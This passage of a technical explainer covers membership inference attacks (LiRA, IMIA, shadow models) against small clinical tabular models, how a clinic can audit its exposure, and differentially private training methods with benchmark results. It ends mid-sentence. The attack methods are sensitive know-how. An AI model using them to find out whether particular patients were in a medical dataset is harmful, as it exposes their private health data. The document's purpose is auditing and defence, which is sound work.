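Suppose the clinic's model is 98% confident about two patients, which gives both a score of 3.9. A loss threshold would treat them identically. The first patient has an unusual combination of blood counts, and shadow models average a score of 4.0 with her record and 1.5 without it. The second is typical, and the averages are 4.2 with his record and 4.0 without it. If the standard deviation is 1 in every case, the likelihood ratio is about 17 for the first patient, which is strong evidence that she was in the table, and 0.96 for the second, which is almost no evidence either way.

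To train models with the neighbour's record in them, an attacker must know in advance whom to test. An "offline" version of the attack needs less computing because it trains only models without the record, then checks whether the clinic's model is surprisingly confident about the record compared with them. Attackers usually train 256 of these "shadow" models. This can take six days on an image benchmark, but Du and colleagues needed about three hours for Purchase-100, and models for a table of 400 rows are so small that the computing required is no obstacle to an attack.

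### What access to the weights adds

All of these are black-box attacks. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) also describes a grey-box attacker, who knows something about the architecture or the data but does not have the weights. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient of the record's loss, which gives the direction and size of the change that training on the record would make to the weights. That change tends to be small for a record the model has already fitted. Song and Mittal compared a published white-box attack with the best black-box attacks on the same networks. The white-box attack reached 73.4% against 67.6% on Purchase-100, and 68.3% against 67.8% on Texas-100, so access to the weights made a moderate difference on the first dataset and almost none on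 the second. A clinic that hands out its model as a file should still test with white-box access, because the recipients will have it.

### Which tables leak most

The gap between training and test accuracy is the best single predictor of attack success. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that attack success rises with the gap, whereas test accuracy alone is a weak predictor of vulnerability. Shokri and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 rows each. Their Adult model had a gap of 0.6 points and an attack precision of 50.3%, barely above chance, while their Texas-100 model had a gap of 15 points and a precision of 69%.

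The gap between training and test accuracy can be wider when there are more classes. On a balanced two-class table, a model that memorises its training rows without learning any general pattern still gets half of the new rows right, so its gap cannot exceed 50 points. With 100 balanced classes, the gap can approach 99 points. More classes also give the attacker more output values to use. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), attacks on an image benchmark became weaker when the model predicted broad categories instead of the original 100 classes.

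The number of columns matters because more columns make people easier to tell apart. Two blood donors in Blood Transfusion can easily share all four values, and then no attack can separate them, whereas two patients described by 6,170 values rarely match on all of them. *TabPATE* finds a moderate correlation between the number of features and attack AUC on tabular foundation models, though table size, the type of label and how unusual each row is also affect the AUC.

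The risk is higher when the training set is small or a class has few records. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) attacks a model that generates artificial rows, and the same attack found more members at a low false positive rate when the training set was smaller. *Assessing differentially private deep learning with Membership Inference* (2019) finds attacks especially effective where some classes have few records. Averages hide the differences between classes. In Shokri and colleagues' Texas-100 attack, precision was above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures and below about 70% for half of them.

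The clinic's table has few rows and probably some very unusual patients, which raise the risk of membership inference, but only two classes and a modest number of columns, which lower it. So nobody can infer its overall risk from the large benchmarks.

### How strong the attacks are now

LiRA's shadow models are of the same type as the model under attack but are trained independently of it. Du and colleagues' attack, IMIA, makes better use of the queries to that model. It first trains a copy to reproduce the attacked model's probabilities on the attacker's own rows, so that the copy behaves as the original does on non-members. It then continues training the copy on 100 rows per class with their true labels, to see how scores shift once a row becomes a member. A test record counts as a member if its score from the attacked model is closer to the shifted scores of its class than to the scores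 the copies gave that record before the further training. IMIA uses ten copies instead of 256 shadow models, and an attack on Purchase-100 takes seven minutes.

| Attack | Purchase: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Purchase: attack accuracy | Texas: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Texas: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, records not known in advance | 0.06% | 62.1% | 0.17% | 65.0% |
| IMIA, records not known in advance | 9.5% | 82.5% | 10.6% | 89.9% |
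| LiRA, records known in advance | 11.3% | 86.0% | 24.2% | 90.1% |
| IMIA, records known in advance | 16.6% | 86.7% | 24.9% | 90.8% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, random guessing would identify 0.1% of members. IMIA does much better than LiRA when the attacker must prepare before knowing which records to test. When the attacker can train on the test records, which is the natural assumption for a clinic auditing its own model, plain LiRA does almost as well.

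The Texas columns need caution. Du and colleagues report a validation accuracy of 78.7% for their Texas model, while other studies get between 51% and 57% on nominally the same task, so something in the preparation must differ. LiRA's scores vary as much between studies. Wang and colleagues used 20 shadow models and got an accuracy of 66% on Purchase-100, finding 1.0% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. A low LiRA score may reflect only a weak version of the attack.

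Another reason to read the table as an upper estimate of what outsiders can do is that researchers normally pick the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate using the true membership labels, which a real attacker doesn't have. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) sets the threshold on shadow models instead and assumes that at most 10% of candidates are members. The thresholds transferred badly, and precision was often far too low to identify members with confidence.

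### Attacks that disagree

Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks, six times each with different random seeds, and compared the lists of members each run found. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of people on both by the number on at least one, so two runs that each find 100 members and have 57 in common score 0.4. Reruns of the same attack averaged below 0.4, except for the loss threshold, which involves no randomness and always returns the same list. Most of the variation came from randomly dividing the attacker's data into shadow training sets, and changing the starting weights had little effect.

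The members identified varied even more between attacks. On an image benchmark, the sets of members that two attacks each found in all six runs overlapped by less than 0.1 for most pairs of attacks.

Combining attacks therefore exposes more people. Wang and colleagues kept the records that all six runs of an attack identified as members, then pooled the lists from four attacks. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this found 4.6% of members on Purchase-100, compared with 1.4% for the best single run. On Texas-100 it found 16.5%, compared with 7.8%. The thresholds also relied on the true labels.

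Jebreel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from unstable results, arguing that a person whose flag disappears when the attacker changes the seed can plausibly deny being in the data. This is a good reply to an accusation based on one run, but it helps the clinic less. An attacker can rerun an attack as easily as an auditor can, and a member flagged in every run can't plausibly deny being in the data. The clinic should run at least a loss threshold attack and LiRA, several times each, and keep the list of people found as well as the averages.

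### Four people out of 384

Splitting the Diabetes dataset in half gives 384 members and 384 non-members, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to 3.84 non-members. The auditor therefore sets the threshold so that four non-members score above it, and the true positive rate is the share of members who score above the same threshold. With four false positives out of 384, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying false positive rate is 0.3% to 2.6%.

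Averages are steadier, but still imprecise. With 384 members and 384 non-members, the attack accuracy of 57% in the invented example has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the plausible range is 54% to 60%. An attack that does no better than guessing will have an AUC between 0.46 and 0.54 on 95% of splits, so an AUC of 0.53 on one split of Diabetes is not evidence of either a leak or safety.

Large benchmarks have the same problem when the false positive rate is small enough. Du and colleagues also report results at 0.001%, but their Texas split has 11,221 non-members, so that rate allows only about 0.1 false positives. The result therefore measures how many members the attack finds before its first false positive, which depends on the single highest-scoring non-member. One attack in Jebreel and colleagues' review had 100% precision on a hepatitis table, but it had found only one member.

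Repeating the whole exercise on new random splits helps. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) does this efficiently by training four models on separate parts of a dataset and attacking each in turn, using the other three as shadow models. Repeating this 25 times gave 100 attacks per dataset. On Diabetes, though, four separate parts would leave each model with only 96 training rows, and a model trained on so few would overfit far more than the one the clinic means to publish.

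For a small table, it is better to let the parts overlap. The auditor trains, say, 64 models, each on a random half of all 768 rows, so that every patient is in about 32 of them. Each model is the target once, with the other 63 as LiRA's shadow models. This gives 64 scores at full training size. The scores are not independent, because the same 768 people appear in all of them, so dividing their spread by √64 gives an error bar that is too narrow. The auditor can get a more accurate one by resampling the patients, keeping each patient's results from all 64 models together, and recomputing the average each time.

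The same 64 models give each patient an individual score. In the LiRA example, the unusual patient's "in" and "out" averages were 2.5 standard deviations apart. By the formula for two bell curves in the previous section, an attacker with a 1% false positive rate would identify her 57% of the time. The typical patient's averages were 0.2 apart, which lowers the rate to 1.7%. The false positive rate here is measured across retrained models rather than other people, so it doesn't depend on just four patients. The calculation assumes that the scores follow a bell curve out to the tails, which 32 values cannot confirm.

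The largest distance measured for any patient tends to overstate that patient's exposure. With 32 models on each side, the measured distance has a standard error of 0.25. Among 768 patients with no leakage, the largest measured distance would typically be 0.8, and that patient would seem exposed 6% of the time. The auditor can avoid this bias by using half of the models to choose the most exposed patients and the other half to measure their exposure.

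Song and Mittal's *privacy risk score* needs much less computing. It is the probability that a record is a member given the model's output, calculated with Bayes' rule from the distributions of shadow-model confidence. In the clinic's confidence table, 10 members and 1 non-member had a confidence above 0.99, so, with members and non-members equally common, each of those patients has a risk score of 10/11, or 91%. The score describes one trained model, so retraining can change it, and here it depends on a single non-member.

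The auditor should train and attack the defended model on the same splits as the undefended one, using shadow models that also train with noise. An outlier that lands in the training half of a split then affects both models, so much of the resulting variation cancels when the auditor takes the difference in attack results split by split.

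## Adding noise during training on a small table

To defend a model, the clinic has to add random noise to the finished weights, to the formula that training minimises, to each training step or, for decision trees, to counts of records. In each case, the amount of noise needed depends on how much one patient's record can change the result, and one record in 600 can change it much more than one in 10,000.

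The Diabetes benchmark has 768 patients and 8 features. Holding back a fifth of the patients for testing leaves 614 training rows, a useful contrast with a table of 10,000 rows and the same 8 features.

### Noise on the finished weights

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss on a row x under weights w is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Training looks for the weights that minimise

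J(w) = average loss over the n rows + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The second term, the regulariser, discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2011) gives two ways to make this model private. The simpler one, *output perturbation*, trains the model as usual and then adds one random vector to its weights. The sensitivity is the furthest the trained weights can move when one row changes, and it is at most 2/(nλ) if every row has length at most 1.

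1. The gradient of the loss on one row is the row itself multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so its length is at most 1. Each row has a share of 1/n in the average, so replacing one row changes the gradient of J by at most 2/n, whatever the weights are.
2. The regulariser makes J curve upwards in every direction. At a distance r from the minimum, the gradient of J has a length of at least λr.
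3. At the new minimum, the gradient of the new J is zero, so the gradient of the old J there has a length of at most 2/n. The new minimum therefore lies within (2/n)/λ of the old one.

With λ = 0.01, one patient can move the weights by up to 0.33 in a table of 614 rows and by up to 0.02 in a table of 10,000. The noise vector points in a random direction, and its average length is this maximum shift, the sensitivity, times the number of features, divided by ε. With eight features and ε = 1, the average length is about 2.6 for the small table and 0.16 for the large one.

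A linear classifier's label depends only on the direction of its weights. If the trained weights have a length of 4, noise of length 2.6 typically turns them by about 30 degrees, which changes many predictions, while noise of length 0.16 turns them by about 2 degrees. The formula divides by the product of n and ε, so going from 10,000 rows to 614 increases the noise as much as keeping all 10,000 and lowering ε from 1 to 0.06.

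Doubling the regularisation strength λ halves the noise. Raising λ also shrinks the weights, but at first by a smaller factor, so a private model usually needs stronger regularisation than an undefended one. Once the regulariser dominates, the weights shrink as fast as the noise, and raising λ further doesn't help.

Wide tables are a problem for this kind of noise because its length grows in proportion to the number of columns, and a categorical feature with ten values usually becomes ten yes/no columns. The length of Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number of columns. Gaussian noise at μ = 0.4 has the same ceiling on TPR at a 1% FPR as ε = 1. Its average length is about 2.2 for 8 columns, only slightly shorter than the 2.6 at ε = 1, but about 8 for 100 columns, compared with 33.

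In experiments on synthetic data, *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) found that output perturbation raises the non-private model's whole error curve by a fixed amount, equal to the variance of the noise. Starting from a better non-private model therefore doesn't reduce the error that the noise adds.

The proof also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. If the solver stops within a distance τ of it, the sensitivity rises by up to 2τ. With 614 rows, the clinic can run the solver until τ is negligible.

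### Noise in the objective

The second method of Chaudhuri and colleagues, *objective perturbation*, adds the noise before training. It draws a random vector b and minimises J(w) + b·w/n. The extra term shifts the minimum in a random direction, and the clinic publishes the weights at the new minimum.

For 614 rows, λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, b has an average length of about 17, so it tilts the surface by 17/614, or 0.028. The minimum moves by roughly this tilt divided by the surface's curvature. If the regulariser provided the only curvature, the minimum would move by 0.028/0.01, or 2.8, slightly worse than output perturbation. But if the rows have length close to 1, spread evenly over the 8 features, and the predicted probabilities are near 0.5 for most patients, the data add curvature of about 0.031 in every direction, and the minimum moves by only 0.7. Output perturbation cannot use less noise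 in this case, because its noise has to cover the worst possible table, in which the data add no curvature.

The method uses part of the privacy budget ε for a correction, because changing one row also changes the curvature slightly. For logistic regression the correction is 2 ln(1 + 1/(4nλ)), where n is the number of rows and λ is the regularisation strength. With λ = 0.01, it subtracts 0.08 from ε for 614 rows and 0.005 for 10,000. If ε is no larger than the correction, the method increases λ. At ε = 0.05 on the small table, λ would rise from 0.01 to 0.032.

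Chaudhuri and colleagues found objective perturbation generally more accurate than output perturbation on real benchmark data. *Towards Practical Differential Privacy in Data Analysis* (2022) uses objective perturbation for the same reason, in a version with Gaussian noise and a δ above zero, which suits wider tables.

Both methods need a convex loss, one whose surface has a single valley. Objective perturbation also needs a smooth loss, so it can't use the usual loss of a support vector machine, which has a kink, unless a smooth approximation replaces it. Neural networks are not convex, so there is no comparable formula for how far one record can move their final weights. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that adding worst-case noise to the finished weights would make the model useless. Their alternative, DP-SGD, limits each record's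 influence at every step of training and adds noise to hide it.

### One step of DP-SGD

The method has four settings besides the learning rate: the sampling rate q, the clipping norm C, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps T.

1. Put each record into the batch with probability q, independently of the others. With 614 rows and q = 0.05, the batch has about 31 records, and the exact number varies.
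2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than C to length C, keeping its direction. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size, qn. The actual size would itself depend on who was in the batch.
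7. Move the weights a short way against this noisy average, with the learning rate setting the distance.

Clipping makes a privacy guarantee possible. Without it, an unusual patient whom the model predicts badly can have a very long gradient, with no upper limit known in advance. After clipping, adding or removing that patient changes the sum of gradients by at most C, and the noise is scaled to C.

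Everything after step 5 is post-processing, so the clinic can pass the noisy gradients to any optimiser. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* trains its private baselines with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The guarantee also covers an attacker who sees the weights after every step, so it holds if the clinic hands out its model as a file.

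Computing one gradient per record makes each pass through the data take 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training, according to Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*. For a few hundred rows and a small model, this still takes only minutes.

The sampling in step 1 is easy to get wrong. Abadi and colleagues note that, for efficiency, programmers usually shuffle the records and cut them into equal batches, while the privacy analysis assumes that each record is sampled independently. The clinic should check that its software samples the way its privacy calculation assumes, or use the full table at every step, which requires no sampling.

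### Adding up the cost of many steps

If every record is in every batch, each step is a Gaussian release with sensitivity C and noise of standard deviation Cσ, so its μ is 1/σ. The combined μ of T steps is √T/σ. For 100 steps at a total μ of 0.4, the clinic needs σ = 10/0.4 = 25. This calculation assumes that one record is added or removed. Replacing a record can change the sum by 2C, so the same μ then requires σ = 50.

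A *privacy accountant* is the calculation that turns the noise at each step into a guarantee for the whole run. The true protection at a given σ is the same whichever accountant the clinic uses, but a crude accountant proves less about it, so the clinic has to add more noise to reach the same stated ε. A μ of 0.4 corresponds to ε = 1.56 at δ = 10⁻⁵. These are the noise multipliers that different calculations require for that ε over 100 full-batch steps:

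| How the accountant combines 100 steps | σ needed |
|---|---|
| adding up the ε and δ of each step | about 370 |
| strong composition theorem | about 200 |
| moments accountant | about 32 |
| Gaussian differential privacy | 25 |

The simple sum overstates the total because it assumes the worst case for privacy at every step. The *privacy loss* of a step is the logarithm of how much more likely its output was with the patient's record than without it. It depends on the noise drawn and can be positive at one step and negative at the next, so the total grows roughly with √T instead of T. The strong composition theorem uses this fact for any kind of noise. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues also uses the shape of the Gaussian. It computes a set of averages of the privacy loss (the log moments) at each step, adds them up over the run, and converts the totals into an ε for the chosen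 δ.

The moments accountant also handles random batches. Abadi and colleagues give the example of 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The strong composition theorem gives ε = 9.34 for this run, so the ceiling on attack accuracy is practically 100%. The moments accountant gives ε = 1.26, which lowers the ceiling to 78%.

Newer accountants compute the distribution of the total privacy loss numerically. Bao and Bindschaedler describe one that allows 1.5 times as many steps as the moments accountant for the same budget. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an accountant that uses the central limit theorem to express the whole run as a single μ. This μ is an approximation for long runs and not a bound, so *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* computes the privacy loss numerically and finds the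 smallest μ valid for the actual number of steps. These improvements reduce the noise without weakening the guarantee, so the clinic should use the most exact accountant its software offers.

### What the noise does to 614 rows

In the full-batch run with σ = 25 and C = 1, the noise added to the sum of gradients has a standard deviation of 25 per parameter, whatever the size of the table. Averaging divides this by the number of rows, which leaves about 0.04 per parameter for 614 rows and 0.0025 for 10,000.

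Training adds noise to every parameter, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A network with two hidden layers of 95 units each has about 10,000 parameters on the Diabetes features. The noise added at each step has length 0.04 × 100, or about 4, while the average gradient has length at most 1. With 10,000 rows, the noise for the same network has length 0.25. For a logistic regression with 9 weights, including the intercept, the noise has length 0.12 on the small table.

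Comparing noise and gradient in a single step overstates the effect of the noise, because noise partly cancels over a run while the gradient keeps pointing in similar directions. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise is 10 times that of one step, while a perfectly steady gradient would add up to 100 times its length, so the noise-to-gradient ratio could fall from 4 to 0.4. In practice, different patients' gradients largely cancel each other, and the average is much shorter than 1. If its length is 0.1, the accumulated noise is still four times as large as the accumulated gradient after 100 steps.

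A rough rule for model size comes from comparing the privacy noise with the error the clinic already accepts from having only n patients. The average of n clipped gradients differs from the population average by a vector of length up to about 1/√n, which is 0.04 for 614 rows. Averaged over the run, the privacy noise on p parameters has length √p/(μn). The two are equal when p = μ²n, which at μ = 0.4 is about 100 parameters for 614 rows and 1,600 for 10,000. The loss from noise is small relative to the loss from the small sample in models well below this size, and much larger in models far above it.

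This rule overstates the effect of noise on large models, because much of the noise is added to combinations of weights that hardly affect the predictions. But it does show why extra rows help so much. Sampling error falls with the square root of n, while privacy noise falls with n, so four times as many patients cut sampling error to a half and privacy noise to a quarter.

### Choosing the settings

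The accuracy lost to noise rises with the number of parameters, so the first decision is which model to train. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* trained a private logistic regression and a private network with one hidden layer on 33 tables of up to 100,000 rows. It compared both with an undefended logistic regression by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. At μ = 0.1, the private logistic regression lost 0.093 in AUC and the network lost 0.148. At μ = 0.4, the losses were similar, at 0.047 and 0.051. At μ = 1.6, the private logistic regression still lost 0.024, while the network matched the undefended logistic regression.

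Abadi and colleagues found, by contrast, that adding hidden units did not lower the private model's accuracy on MNIST, a benchmark of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better. But MNIST has about a hundred times as many records as the Diabetes table, so this is weak evidence for a clinic. With a few hundred rows and a μ below about 0.4, logistic regression is the better default.

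Removing columns helps for the same reason. Abadi and colleagues lost about 2% accuracy when they skipped a step that privately compressed 784 pixels into 60 numbers. The clinic can drop features without using any of its privacy budget if it chooses them on medical grounds, before looking at the data.

#### Feature scaling

For logistic regression, a record's gradient is the row multiplied by the prediction error, so features with large values dominate it. Suppose a patient is 45 years old, has a white-cell subset count of 500 and takes a particular drug, recorded as 1. After clipping to length 1, the gradient is about 0.996 for the count, 0.09 for age and 0.002 for the drug. Training adds noise of the same scale to all three, so the model can learn almost nothing about the drug.

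The usual remedy is to shift and scale every feature to a similar range. Computing the averages and ranges from the patients' data also uses privacy budget, but the clinic can set limits from general medical knowledge, such as an age of 18 to 100, without using any. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* had a language model suggest limits for five tables from the public descriptions of their columns. On four of the tables, classification was about as accurate as with limits taken from the real minimum and maximum.

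#### Clipping norm

A large C means more noise, since the noise has standard deviation Cσ. A small C distorts the average gradient. Suppose nine patients have gradients of length 1 in one direction and an unusual tenth has a gradient of length 10 in the opposite direction. Without clipping, the average is 0.1 in the tenth patient's direction. With C = 1, it is 0.8 in the other direction. Clipping thus protects the unusual patient partly by making the model learn less from her. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* warns that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases.

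Abadi and colleagues recommend setting the clipping threshold C to the median length of the unclipped gradients, though measuring this on the real table also uses some of the privacy budget. The choice of C matters less in more recent work. If C is so small that nearly every gradient is clipped, changing it scales the signal and the noise equally, and the learning rate can compensate. Bao and Bindschaedler describe one method that merges C into the learning rate and another, automatic clipping, that removes C by dividing each gradient by its own length plus a small constant.

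#### Batch size and number of steps

Training on random batches reduces the privacy loss of each step, which falls with the square of the sampling rate according to *Lap2* (2026), but it also means dividing the noise by fewer records. For 100 steps at μ = 0.4, a sampling rate of 5% reduces σ from 25 to about 1.4 by the central limit approximation, though the exact figure is somewhat higher. The noise on the average gradient is then σ/31, or about 0.046 per parameter, slightly more than the 0.041 of the full batch. The average of 31 patients is also a less accurate estimate of the gradient than the average of 614.

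Small batches do more to save computing time than to protect privacy, and training on 614 rows takes little time anyway. Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size is roughly the square root of the number of records, about 25 here, but most of the later studies in Bao and Bindschaedler's survey recommend larger batches with a higher σ. The clinic can start with the full table as one batch.

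If the clinic takes four times as many steps, σ has to double to keep the same privacy guarantee, but each step can be a quarter as long. The steps then cover the same total distance with the same accumulated noise, so long runs with a low learning rate are reasonable. Abadi and colleagues fix the number of steps and the noise in advance, because choosing them in response to the results complicates the guarantee.

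#### Tuning on other people's data

The two private baselines in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* give a recent starting point. After a search on eight separate datasets, its settings were:

| | Logistic regression | Network with 64 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping norm C | 0.1 | 5 |
| Sampling rate q | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Passes through the data | 1,000 | 250 |
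| Learning rates to try | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.0003 to 0.01 |

The hyperparameter search was run on other datasets, so it used none of the privacy budget for the tables in the final comparison. Only the learning rate had to be chosen separately for each table, because no single value worked reliably everywhere, and that choice uses part of the budget.

The clinic should be more sceptical of published tricks. Bao and Bindschaedler reran 11 methods that claimed record accuracy for private training on images. Their results were consistent with all 11 papers in the original set-ups, but only 7 methods fully delivered the claimed improvement on other datasets or with other networks. The papers on the other four had often reported a single run or tested on few tasks. The added noise makes a lucky run more likely than in ordinary training, so Bao and Bindschaedler compare methods over repeated runs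 with a paired test. The clinic needs such comparisons even more because it has only 154 test patients.

### Trees and additive models

Many of the best models for tables are forests of decision trees, which don't train by gradient descent. A decision tree splits the patients by questions such as "is the glucose level above 130?" until they reach a *leaf*, and it predicts the most common label there. A private tree adds noise to the count of each label in each leaf.

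Every patient is in exactly one leaf of each tree, so adding one patient changes one count per tree by 1, however many leaves the tree has. In a forest of 100 trees, the patient changes 100 counts, and the Euclidean length of that change is 10. At μ = 0.4, the noise on every count therefore has a standard deviation of 25, the same as σ for 100 steps of DP-SGD.

A tree with three levels of splits has eight leaves, so with 614 rows each leaf has about 77 patients. If two thirds of the patients in a leaf have diabetes, they outnumber the others by about 26. The noise on that difference has a standard deviation of 35, so it often reverses the leaf's majority. With 10,000 rows, each leaf has about 1,250 patients, the difference is about 417, and the same noise hardly matters. Adding up the votes of 100 trees cancels part of the noise on the small table too, but with six levels of splits the average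 leaf there has fewer than ten patients.

The other difficulty is choosing the splits. An ordinary tree tries many splits on the data and keeps the best, and each comparison uses some of the privacy budget. Most private forests that avoid this choose their splits at random and use the data only to label the leaves. Lebeda, Erb and colleagues (2026) use a toy example in *Lumberjack* to show that such trees can fail even without noise, because many of the splits fall where there are no patients.

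Lumberjack builds deep random trees, then uses part of the privacy budget to find which branches hold enough patients to keep. Testing all 31 levels of a tree would give a sensitivity of √31, or about 5.6, because each patient counts towards one node at every level. Lumberjack instead tests the middle level first. If a node there has enough patients, all the nodes above it must too, and if it has too few, so must all the nodes below it. The algorithm then repeats this on the undecided levels. Each patient affects at most five tests, so the sensitivity drops to √5, or about 2.2.

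Lumberjack consistently outperformed earlier private forests on benchmark datasets. Some of the improvement comes from privacy accounting. Most earlier forests used pure ε guarantees, under which the total privacy loss of a 100-tree forest grows in proportion to the number of trees instead of its square root.

*Boosting* builds trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. A private version caps every patient's error and adds noise to the sum of errors in each leaf, and every round adds to the total privacy loss. An *explainable boosting machine* applies boosting to one feature at a time, so its prediction is a sum of separate curves, for example one for age and one for glucose. Its private form, DP-EBM, first divides each feature's values into bins and publishes a noisy count of the patients in each bin. It then repeatedly adds noise to the sum of errors in groups of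 bins, which it chooses at random so that the choice adds no privacy loss.

With 8 features, each patient appears in one bin per feature, so the sensitivity of the counts is √8, or 2.8. At μ = 0.4, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 7. With 16 bins per feature, the average bin holds 38 patients in a table of 614 and 625 in a table of 10,000. The noise is therefore 18% of the average count in the small table and 1% in the large one, before the rounds of boosting have used any of the privacy budget. On a table of 614 patients, the clinic should use few bins and few rounds.

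Lebeda and colleagues found privacy flaws in more than 10 earlier papers on differentially private forests, including every one they reviewed that chose its splits from the data. Those methods do not satisfy the guarantees their papers state, so their reported ε is a poor guide to how well they protect anyone. Lumberjack was still substantially more accurate than their published results.

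## Results on Purchase-100 and Texas-100

Most published measurements of how noise affects models trained on tabular data use Purchase-100 or Texas-100. Both have 100 classes, and researchers usually train on about 10,000 rows, so these experiments have far more data than the clinic but a much harder classification task. Three studies, from 2019, 2020 and 2022, seem to conflict. In the 2019 study, a private model on Purchase-100 lost 87% of its accuracy at ε = 1. In the 2022 study, accuracy on the same benchmark fell only from 84% to 70% at ε = 5.8, and the attack did little better than guessing.

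### Logistic regression on Purchase-100, 2019

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, listed the privacy budgets (ε) used in earlier work, which ranged from 0.01 to 369,200. They then trained their own models at ε from 0.01 to 1,000 and attacked each one.

They drew 10,000 rows of Purchase-100 for training and another 10,000 as non-members, and kept only 100 of the 600 products as columns. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The private versions clipped each record's gradient to length 1 and used δ = 10⁻⁵. The results below are averages over five runs and use the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues, which did better than a shadow-model attack on the logistic regression.

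The undefended logistic regression correctly classified 94.2% of its training rows and 69.5% of new ones. *Accuracy loss* is the fraction of this 69.5% test accuracy that a private model loses, so a loss of 0.28 leaves a test accuracy of 50%. The ε values come from Rényi accounting, which generalises the moments accountant.

| ε | Accuracy loss | Test accuracy | Members exposed at 5% FPR, out of 10,000 |
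|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 9% | 23 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 38% | 174 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 50% | 270 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 62% | 406 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 64% | 473 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 68% | 566 |
| undefended | 0 | 69.5% | 716 |

Accuracy falls steeply below ε = 10, which the model's size helps to explain. With 100 columns and 100 classes, the logistic regression has 10,100 weights, including one intercept per class. By the rough rule for model size, privacy noise starts to outweigh sampling error at about μ²n weights. For 10,000 rows, that threshold is about 40,000 weights at ε = 10, 12,500 at ε = 5 and 700 at ε = 1. The model is therefore well below the threshold at ε = 10 but has about 14 times the threshold number of weights at ε = 1.

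The counts of exposed members are harder to interpret. A blind guesser who flags 5% of non-members also flags 5% of members, or 500 people. Only the undefended model and the private models at ε = 500 and above exceed that. At ε = 1 the attack apparently found 23 members, far fewer than blind guessing would.

Jayaraman and Evans set the attack's threshold to give the tolerated false positive rate, then counted the members who scored above it. Under that description, the counts at small ε are impossible. Differential privacy limits the ratio between the rates at which an attack flags members and non-members, in both directions, so an attack that flags 5% of non-members must also flag at least about 5% × e^(−ε) of members. At ε = 0.01 this is 495 members, or 490 if the guarantee covers replacing a record, but the reported count is 0.

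According to a footnote, the undefended neural network on CIFAR-100, an image benchmark, exposed no members at a 1% false positive rate because no threshold kept false positives that low. A zero can therefore mean that the attack had no usable threshold, and a small count may mean that the real false positive rate was well below 5%. Jayaraman and Evans do not explain the low counts for private models, so these counts are not evidence that noise made the attack worse than chance.

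The attack was also weak against the model trained without noise. At a 5% false positive rate it found 716 members, 1.4 times chance, and at a 1% rate it found 102, where blind guessing would find 100. The model still leaked membership on average. Its training accuracy was 24.7 points higher than its test accuracy, so guessing "member" whenever the model predicts the correct label gives an attack accuracy of 62%.

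Jayaraman and Evans concluded that settings with little accuracy loss gave little effective privacy, and that settings with strong privacy gave useless models. Their results support the second claim for models trained as theirs were. The first may also be true, but an attack that barely beats guessing on the undefended model cannot show how much protection the noise added.

#### The same ε under four accountants

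Jayaraman and Evans mainly set out to compare privacy accountants. For each ε, they trained the same model with the noise that each of four accountants required. At ε = 10, simply adding up the privacy loss of every step and using the strong composition theorem both gave an accuracy loss of 0.97. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a definition that tracks the privacy loss more closely, gave 0.83, and Rényi accounting gave 0.28.

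At a fixed ε, the newer definitions add less noise and expose more members, which Jayaraman and Evans described as a drawback. At a fixed accuracy, the difference almost disappears. Simple addition at ε = 1,000 gave an accuracy loss of 0.12 and 427 exposed members, while Rényi accounting at ε = 50 gave 0.11 and 406. Accuracy and leakage both depend on the noise, and the accountant only determines which ε corresponds to that noise.

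Without noise, the neural network correctly classified 98.2% of its training rows but only 60.5% of new ones, nine points below the logistic regression. Even at ε = 1,000, the network lost 37% of its accuracy when privacy losses were simply added up, but with Rényi accounting it was nearly as accurate as the undefended one.

### The ratio φ, 2020

A drop in attack AUC and a drop in test accuracy are on different scales, which makes it hard to say whether a defence was worth its cost. Bernau, Grassal, Robl and Kerschbaum proposed a ratio for this in *Assessing differentially private deep learning with Membership Inference*, a 2020 preprint that they published in 2021. If *u* marks the undefended model, *d* the defended one, and C is the number of classes, the ratio is

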